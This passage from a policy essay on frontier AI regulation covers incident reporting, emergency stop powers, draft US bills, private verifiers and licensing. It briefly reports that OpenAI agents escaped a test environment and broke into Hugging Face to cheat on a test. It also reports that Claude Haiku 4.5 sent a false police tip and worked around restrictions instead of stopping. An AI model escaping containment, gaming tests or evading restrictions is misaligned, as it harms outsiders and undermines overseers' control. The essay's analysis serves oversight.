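| RAISE Act, New York, from January 1, 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
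| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | Serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |

The EU's separate reporting deadlines for high-risk systems will matter in practice only when the delayed duties for those systems begin.

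Coverage is another weakness. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under the law, and that only OpenAI was publicly known to count as a large one. Other companies may have been above the threshold without saying so.

California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which favors developers that don't look very hard. A law could correct this by also requiring developers to search their records regularly, or by starting the deadline when a competent company would have noticed the incident. It should probably cover near-misses too, with less paperwork. In aviation, near-misses are much more common than crashes and have many of the same causes, so authorities have long collected reports of them and often protect the pilots who file those reports.

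The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature an annual report from January 1, 2027. This will give the public its first official view of the Californian incident reports. The annual report will be anonymised, so readers may learn how many incidents happened but not whose models caused them.

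### Two incidents and who noticed them

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to get from their test environment onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on their test, as Stan (2026) recounts in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first because it was watching its own systems, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until days later.

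Officials in Brussels had even less information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post", as Yicai reports in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (2026). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The complaint is fair, but the law was partly responsible. Although developers already had to report serious incidents to the EU, the Commission couldn't yet enforce this in July. The Act's definition of a serious incident also centres on outcomes such as death, disrupted infrastructure and serious damage to property, so it may not cover a break-in that another company contains. The code of practice is clearer, since it sets a deadline specifically for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

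In the other case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July, and nobody noticed for some time. Anthropic disclosed it on October 9, along with other unintended actions on real websites during its evaluations and internal use. In most of those cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune and The Business Times reported that month that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

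The spam filter protected detectives from a false lead, but it also meant that the person most likely to complain never saw the tip. When an agent does minor harm to a stranger, the stranger often deletes the message without reporting it. The developer then has to find the incident in its own logs, and random checks are a poor way to do that. Suppose a company runs 100 million agent sessions, and in ten of them the agent contacts an outsider without permission. If staff and monitors review a random 1% of sessions, the chance that they see at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Searching every session for forms that an agent submitted to outside websites would take little work by comparison, and would probably have found the false tip.

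Haiku is also Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. A regulator that required close monitoring of only the most capable models might well have missed it.

The US guidance recommends that companies give affected outsiders a way to report incidents. Regulators could run a reporting channel as well, because a victim often doesn't know which developer to call. Bollinger and colleagues think outsiders can detect more than they do now, especially from transcripts that users publish and from work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires. They concede that public evidence alone can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Developers and cloud companies hold much of the best evidence, such as records of calls to a model.

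### From a question to a stop

Once officials know about a problem, they need a proportionate response. The mildest is a request for information, which leaves the system running and sometimes solves the problem by prompting the company to look into it. A corrective measure requires a change, such as a new filter or a lower spending limit. A restriction removes some users, tools or markets. Withdrawal takes the model off the market, and recall also involves trying to get back what customers already have.

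In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act covers most of this range. The Commission can request that a developer of a general-purpose model:

- take appropriate measures to comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This will probably be the normal outcome, because the company knows which repair is practical and the Commission avoids a long dispute. But the company may offer the repair that costs it least. Officials need enough technical knowledge to recognise this, and they should test the repair before accepting it.

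Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company can be fined for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a measure under Article 93, refusing access for an evaluation, or giving misleading answers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) stresses that refusing a request for information is enough by itself for a fine. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

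Fines in California are far smaller, at up to $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in that much in about 13 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. A fine as large as the European one gives directors a reason to respond to the regulator, but it doesn't stop an agent that is deleting records now.

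Regulators need a separate power to stop a system in an emergency. Article 93 of the EU AI Act has no emergency procedure, and it allows measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation, which could take weeks. The UK government has no statutory power to halt a model, as the Commons committee complained in November. The US government acted within days against Fable 5 in June, but it did not publish a finding.

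### Who may stop a model

Anthropic, whose models that order took offline, has since made its own proposals to Congress. In June it published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued that governments should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been circulating.

Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

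Commerce couldn't then issue an order itself. As Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, it would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, users and the public.

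One reasonable argument for giving the decision to a judge is that an official who can switch off a company's main product can also use that threat to punish the company for something else. Anthropic has had serious disputes with the executive branch, and Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. A court hears both sides, has to give reasons, and doesn't report to the president. It can also act quickly, since American judges can grant temporary orders within hours.

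The draft's test for when the government can block a model is harder to defend than its choice of who decides. The draft requires the risk to be imminent, whereas Anthropic's June framework defined catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". A model that could help someone build a biological weapon over the next year poses a material risk, but a judge might not call it imminent until the person had nearly finished, when blocking the model would achieve little.

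Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft doesn't direct the court to consider the harm from leaving a model available. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $20 billion in damage next month, and suspending it for the month would cost $400 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, two and a half times the cost of the suspension. A judge could consider the expected damage, but the draft would direct their attention only to the cost of the suspension.

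The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it wouldn't let Commerce set standards for what counts as safe. Hashim thinks the draft may make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, though he considers its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research good. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and will revise the bill.

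The dispute has continued in Congress. Three senators from both parties were close to proposing their own bill when disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to a Punchbowl story relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)…*. Anthropic wanted companies to be required to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

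American safety law already uses both approaches. In a mine, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out immediately, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards. In most other workplaces, federal officials have to ask a court to stop the danger if the employer won't. The procedure for mines is faster because conditions underground can kill people before a court can act. An agent that is attacking outside systems resembles the mine, while a model whose safeguards seem somewhat weaker than its developer promised is closer to the ordinary workplace, and holding a hearing before acting on it would usually do little harm.

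A sensible law could combine fast action by the regulator with review by a judge. The regulator could order a stop for up to seven days if it had reasonable grounds and gave written reasons. To extend the order, it would have to persuade a judge, who would weigh the harm from stopping the system against the harm from letting it run and could hear secret evidence in private. The regulator couldn't renew an expired order on the same facts. Under this law, the government would have had to defend its June 12 order against Fable 5 by June 19, eleven days before it lifted the order. Officials could still have acted on the first day, and Anthropic would have got the hearing it wanted.

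This leaves some risk of abuse, since even a week offline can cost a company a lot. Compensating companies for orders that a court finds baseless would help, but officials might become too cautious if the money came from the regulator's own budget.

### A hypothetical incident, hour by hour

Suppose a software firm sells a booking agent to clinics. The agent runs on a developer's hosted model, and so do similar agents from 30 other firms. The developer updates the model overnight. From 08:00, the new version mistakes many follow-up appointments for duplicates and cancels them. The first firm's agents wrongly cancel 1,000 appointments an hour, and the other firms' agents cancel 3,000 an hour between them.

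- **08:00.** The cancellations begin. The agents have permission to cancel appointments, so no alarm goes off.
- **10:00.** Receptionists at two clinics notice missing patients. Each assumes that a colleague made a mistake. The agents have now cancelled 8,000 appointments.
- **12:00.** Another clinic phones the software firm. An engineer searches the logs and finds that cancellations jumped at 08:00 in every clinic.
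- **13:00.** The firm removes its agents' permission to cancel but lets them keep making bookings. The total has reached 20,000.
- **14:00.** The firm writes to the developer's ordinary support address, because it has no other contact. The message waits for three hours.
- **17:00.** A developer's engineer reproduces the fault. Going back to the old version would reopen a security hole that the update closed, so managers argue about what to do.
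- **19:00.** The developer calls the regulator. An official asks which firms use the new version and tells the developer to preserve its logs.
- **20:00.** The official orders the developer to block cancellations of medical appointments by the new version. The order expires in 72 hours.
- **21:00.** The developer's new filter takes effect. The agents have cancelled 44,000 appointments.

The next day, the regulator publishes its reasons, and the firms use the logs to restore the bookings. Most patients lose only time, but a few miss urgent appointments. The developer repairs the model, and the regulator tests the repaired model on old booking requests before letting the order lapse.

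More than half of the cancellations, 24,000, came after 13:00, when one firm already knew what was wrong and had stopped its own agents. The legal order took only an hour. A direct line for incidents could have avoided the three hours in the support queue and saved 9,000 appointments. An automatic limit on unusual numbers of cancellations could have stopped them by 09:00, after 4,000 had gone through.

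Few of the laws above would have helped that day. SB 53 wouldn't require a report without a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk, and the EU code would allow 15 days for a report even if the delays seriously harmed someone's health. Under Anthropic's draft, the government couldn't have blocked the model, because the harm was far too small and came from an ordinary mistake. The official would have had to base the order on health or product law. That may be right, but only if the health regulator has someone on duty who can write a technical order at 20:00.

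### What a stop can reach

A developer can stop a hosted model for everyone within minutes by refusing new requests. It can often act more narrowly, by disabling one tool, suspending some accounts or going back to an older version. But it can do this only if it has built the controls in advance, as the order against Fable 5 showed. A 2025 California Assembly analysis of an earlier text of SB 53 noted that the text didn't require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, as SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have.

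Refusing requests doesn't undo what an agent has already set up. It may have created accounts, scheduled programs or left messages for other agents, as one did in UK AISI's cyber tests. Staff have to revoke its passwords, look for anything it left running, and save the evidence before wiping the machines. The US guidance puts preserving evidence and shutting down agents in the same stage of the response, and recommends that companies verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.

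Suddenly stopping a model can itself do damage when other firms have built it into their products. A hospital's telephone line may stop working, or the product may switch to another model that nobody has tested for the job. The developer usually knows its direct customers but not their customers, so it can't warn the hospital. A regulator could require firms that build on the model to keep a list of who depends on their products and to have a safe fallback, such as passing calls to staff. The regulator could then order a stop in stages, beginning with the dangerous function and giving hospitals a few hours to prepare for the rest. If a firm runs its own copy of the model under licence, the order has to go to that firm or to the cloud company that hosts the copy.

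Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. A regulator can order websites to remove the files, forbid businesses to use the model, and ask cloud companies to stop running it. These steps affect honest users and large operations, which need rented computers. Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable place to detect a rogue agent is at the few cloud companies that run frontier models. Those companies could also cut the agent off. But outsiders can see much less of a model that runs entirely on its owner's machine. For those copies, officials can only warn likely victims and help them fix the weaknesses the model exploits.

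## Who should do the checking: government, outside verifiers or the developer

When an official orders a developer to stop its model from cancelling medical appointments, somebody has to check that the fix works. The developer can check it and report the result, a private firm can check it for a fee, or the regulator can send its own staff. The checker needs enough skill to find a fault and enough independence to report it, but the most skilled people mostly work for the developers.

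California leaves most of the checking to developers and expects officials to verify what the developers report. Three bills under discussion in Congress would give more of the checking to private verifiers or government testers, and one of them would forbid a release until the government approved it.

### Developers manage the risk and officials verify

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but the law doesn't specify how to make a model safe. The framework must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The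 state attorney general can seek penalties if a company departs from its framework or makes false statements about catastrophic risk.

Under what legal scholars call management-based regulation, firms must study their own risks, plan controls and document them. Food processors, for example, have to work out where contamination could enter a production line and how to prevent it at each point. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast this approach with rules that prescribe a technology, such as a filter on a chimney, or a result, such as a limit on smoke. They think it suits industries in which firms differ too much for one technology to fit all of them and officials can't cheaply measure the result. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, since nobody knows the best safeguard and catastrophes are too rare for officials to measure safety by counting them.

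Requiring firms to make plans can change what they do. Bennear (2007) found in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* that factories in US states that required plans for toxic chemicals cut their releases more than factories elsewhere. However, the effect faded after several years, perhaps because the first plans had found the easiest improvements.

A further argument rests on how little anyone knows about AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that officials can check and use to write better rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) likewise presents SB 53's transparency measures as a way to generate evidence. The phrase "trust but verify"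 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047.

So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that officials have no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the act requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator.

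These gaps came from political bargaining. Lawfare recounts that SB 1047 would have required outside audits. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general rewrite its key definitions, but the final law only has the state's technology department send the legislature recommended changes.

Suppose a developer's framework promises "thorough testing by qualified staff" before each release, and two engineers test a new model for an afternoon. An official who reads the published summary may not be able to tell that afternoon from three months of testing. Even a whistleblower with the full records would struggle to prove that the company had broken its promise. Anthropic's August risk report had a similar weakness, and it took an outside evaluator with inside access to point it out.

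Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53 as unfinished. They want California to strengthen its network of evaluators, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The governor's November recommendations for baseline standards and independent checks would fill much of the gap. But passing a law that mainly gathers evidence for the next one is worthwhile only if the next one takes effect before the harm occurs. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause urged senators not to wait and asked for binding standards set by government and mandatory, independent audits.

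### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a market in regulation. The government sets the required result, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and licenses private organisations to achieve it. Each developer must hire one of these organisations, follow its rules and allow its inspections. The organisations compete for clients by finding better or cheaper methods, and the government can revoke the licence of any organisation whose clients fall short. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the proposal comes partly from the industry it would regulate.

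Supporters think a market would develop the missing science faster than an agency could. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government shouldn't simply fund its own testing centre because the tests don't exist yet. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licensed sector would attract investment and talent. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he says that perfect rules frozen in place won't work, and he prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

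The developer would normally pay its evaluators. Anthropic's draft bill allows this as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny. That rules out paying for a favorable result, but evaluators can still hope for repeat business. The US has only about five frontier developers, and a verifier with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one of them left. It would therefore have a reason to please both, even if its contracts didn't tie payment to results.

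Who chooses the verifier also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. It proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and provide funding.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such changes can make a large difference. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were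 about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear which mattered most, and rechecking a chimney's emissions is much easier than rechecking a language model.

Checking the verifiers is probably the hardest part. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would judge them by results, which could work for common harms such as fraud but not for rare catastrophes. If clients of a careless verifier had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and clients of a careful one had a 0.1% chance, the careless verifier would still have a 90% chance of a spotless record after ten years (0.99^10), compared with 99% for the careful one. The government probably couldn't tell them apart until after a catastrophe.

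Officials would therefore need to test the verifiers. They could give each one a model with deliberately planted weaknesses and count how many it finds. They could also repeat some of its work without warning. If officials repeat a random 5% of a verifier's reports and can recognise a false one, a verifier that falsifies 20 reports has about a 64% chance of being caught (1 − 0.95^20). But officials who can do this need many of the skills that the market was supposed to supply. They must also be able to revoke a licence, which is difficult if two verifiers each inspect half of the industry.

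The small number of frontier developers weakens the case for a market of private verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the country would have to build a network of private assessors from scratch, and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five laboratories. The case for a market is stronger in the rest of the economy, where thousands of banks, clinics and retailers build on frontier models. No government agency could test every AI agent that handles refunds, but private verifiers could compete for that work and wouldn't depend on any one client.

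### The auditors under the White House accord

The US government has already persuaded leading companies to use outside auditors, though without licensing them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, and in early December they agreed its first deadlines with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

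The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the timetable, each company hires its auditor up to a month before the company's own minimum standards are due. The auditor could use that month to criticise the draft standards, but it could just as easily end up confirming that the company follows whatever standards the company finds convenient.

The accord's one real advantage is that work can begin within weeks instead of waiting for a statute. It would come much closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal if the government licensed the auditors, set the standard and received their full reports.

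### What Boeing shows about supervised delegation

Relying on developers or private verifiers seems less risky if the government supervises them. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for decades let employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff supervised about 1,500 of these employees.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The original design let it move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated, but during development Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and allowed the software to act at low speeds. It relied on a single sensor. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about the low-speed change, and in a 2021 settlement Boeing admitted that two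 of its pilots had deceived them. False sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Some Boeing employees checked the company's work on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found cases in which these employees knew about a problem and didn't pass it on. In an internal survey from 2016, about four in ten respondents reported undue pressure.

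The FAA's supervision failed largely because it started from what Boeing chose to report. The agency knew about a mild version of the software, which Boeing then made about four times as powerful. An AI developer may change a model several times a year, and a small change in training can affect behaviour that nobody meant to alter. A supervisor who isn't told about each change will be checking an outdated version of the model.

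Delegation was only part of the problem. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. Agency officials had this evidence and still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came within five months of the first.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA now has to approve the people who act on its behalf, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with them. The FAA also can't delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

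A licensed AI verifier would be more independent than Boeing's delegates, because the developer would be its client rather than its employer, but its supervisor would know far less about AI than the FAA knew about aircraft. The Boeing case doesn't refute the claim that delegation is safe if supervised. But the supervisor must hear about every significant change, speak directly to the people doing the checks, and have its own staff check the newest and most dangerous features. An AI regulator would find each of these harder than the FAA did.

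### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under SB 53, a company can release a model unless somebody finds a reason to stop it, even if officials have been too busy to review it. With a licence, the model stays off the market until they have reviewed it. This matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, and for abilities such as help with biological weapons, where one failure could be catastrophic.

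The obvious weakness is the agency's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same point about a similar proposal, whose requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the agency could keep pace with releases. Epoch AI lists seven numbered versions of GPT-5 in about a year. Five developers releasing models at that rate would submit 35 applications a year. A team that spent 30 days on each could finish about 12, so the agency would need three teams working year-round. With only one, it would have to delay two thirds of the releases or approve them with little scrutiny. Private verifiers could do much of the testing, but officials would still have to judge the results.

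Approval also gives officials power over a company's most valuable product, and they may use that power for reasons unrelated to safety. The current US system shows why people on both the left and the right worry about this.

### The unpublished US framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order's third section requires national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The agencies must then design a voluntary framework for developers to ask whether an unreleased model is covered.

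The administration says this isn't an approval system, and the same section states that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", but notes that a classified benchmark is also what a mandatory system would need.

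Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a general release. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but didn't publish it.

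Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and concludes that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do. Adam Conner, who wrote it, made the same charge in Lawfare in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is especially important to the UK's AISI, which lost access to new American models for 17 days in September.

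Conner works for a left-leaning think tank that often criticises the president, but some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had created an involuntary approval system, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

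The administration and its critics could both be right. No published rule obliges a company to ask for permission, but a company that had seen the government take a competitor's models offline would have a strong reason to ask anyway. We would know more if a leading developer released a comparable model against the government's wishes, but the public record contains no such release so far.

Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully create mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Courts probably offer less protection than this suggests, because they can act only when somebody sues, and a company that has agreed to a request has little to sue over.

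Secrecy makes the system hard to defend even if every decision so far has been sensible. Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's model while letting a favoured rival release its own, or who gives one political party early access before an election. There's no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders couldn't easily tell if it had. Keeping the benchmark's questions classified makes sense because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the list of covered models, the time limit for a decision or the procedure for an appeal.

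Conner wants the government to remain able to restrict a model, but under a temporary power granted by Congress, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The MONITOR Act's supporters can similarly argue that approval already exists in practice and that a statute would at least make it public and open to challenge.

### Government testers inside companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft in early December. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and rates SAFE the strongest of the three.

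| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Standard | Conditions for a licence | No binding federal safety standards | Safety standards set by the government |
| Power to block | No release without approval | Government can block a dangerous model | Commerce Secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
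| Start date | None given by Hashim and colleagues | None given by Hashim and colleagues | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes her calling SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy is a Republican, so SAFE is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. The FRONTIER Act had such support when Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July. That version centred on independent audits and transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the revised version.

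The FRONTIER Act has no binding standards, so it can adapt quickly as the science improves. But a regulator that blocked a model would have to explain from scratch why it was too dangerous. The company could fairly ask what it should have done differently, and a similar company might get a different answer six months later.

Government testers wouldn't depend on fees from the companies they inspect. They could also see models in internal use, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. The SAFE draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or the resources that go into them, and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read the oversight power as allowing a ban on fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against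 outsiders.

Concentrating the work in one department creates a risk beyond the usual worries about resident inspectors. If the same department writes the standard, runs the tests and decides whether to block a model, a mistake in its tests could let every developer's model through, and a political instruction could affect all three steps. The FAA's decision after the first 737 MAX crash shows that officials can have good evidence and still choose badly. A few private evaluators could repeat a sample of the government's tests and publish any disagreement. Stronger state laws would provide another check, though developers would have to satisfy more than one regulator.

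Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is delay. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of it would not take effect until December 2028. If recent trends continue, the best models would gain about 21 points on Epoch AI's scale in those 18 months. An agency needs time to hire testers and write standards, and a badly prepared agency with the power to block releases could do a lot of damage. In the meantime, the auditors that the six companies are hiring could do some of the work if the law gave officials the auditors' unredacted reports.

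### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed combining these arrangements. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

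David Sacks, who had also attacked Anthropic's draft bill, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. A large company can benefit from a costly rule if it hurts smaller rivals more. Compliance costs of $50 million a year, for example, would be about 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million.

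Whether Amodei's plan would do this depends on details such as its thresholds. If it covers only developers at the frontier, most start-ups won't pay anything. The effect of the waiting period is harder to judge. A wait that applied only to the leading developer would help its rivals catch up, so it would be odd for Anthropic to ask for it. If every American developer near the frontier had to wait, the companies already ahead might stay ahead.

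Critics also use "capture" for the opposite problem, in which an industry gets rules that are too weak. Hashim made this complaint about the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, describing it as a victory of the company's business interests over its safety concerns. The November plan seems more demanding because it includes a power over training, while the October draft covered only a model's release or use. The two problems need different remedies. High thresholds and fees proportional to revenue would protect small rivals. To prevent weak rules, someone other than the developer should write the standard, assign the evaluator and decide on redactions.

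In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation and singled out independent monitors inside those companies as one of the most promising ideas. A company's interest in a proposal is a reason to read it closely, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. The monitors could provide real scrutiny or very little, depending on who pays them and whether the company can remove them.

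### What to delegate

Congress's response to the 737 MAX crashes is a reasonable starting point for dividing the work. Government should do its own tests where the feature is new, the harm could be catastrophic and the number of developers is small. Those conditions apply to tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control at the few companies with the most capable models. Some of these tests also need classified information, which officials would be reluctant to share with a private firm.

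Private verifiers make more sense for the many businesses that adapt those models. A verifier that has tested 50 AI agents that handle refunds will know the common faults better than an official who has seen two. The regulator could fund the work through a levy on the businesses and assign verifiers at random from those with the right expertise.

Developers would still test first in every case, because they can find and repair many faults before anyone else sees the model. They should also have to tell the outside inspector about failed tests and later changes. If the inspector finds a serious fault that the developer knew about and didn't report, the penalty should be much larger than for the fault alone. Otherwise a developer could say nothing about known faults and wait to see whether the inspector finds them.

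## The staff, money and independence a regulator needs

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), by the American lawyer Matthew Scherer, compares what legislatures, agencies and courts can do about AI. Elected legislators have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but they usually lack technical knowledge and rely on lobbyists for much of it. An agency can hire specialists, investigate on its own initiative and act before anyone gets hurt. Courts are good at establishing what happened in a particular case, but they have to wait until harm has occurred and mostly hear the evidence the two sides choose to present.

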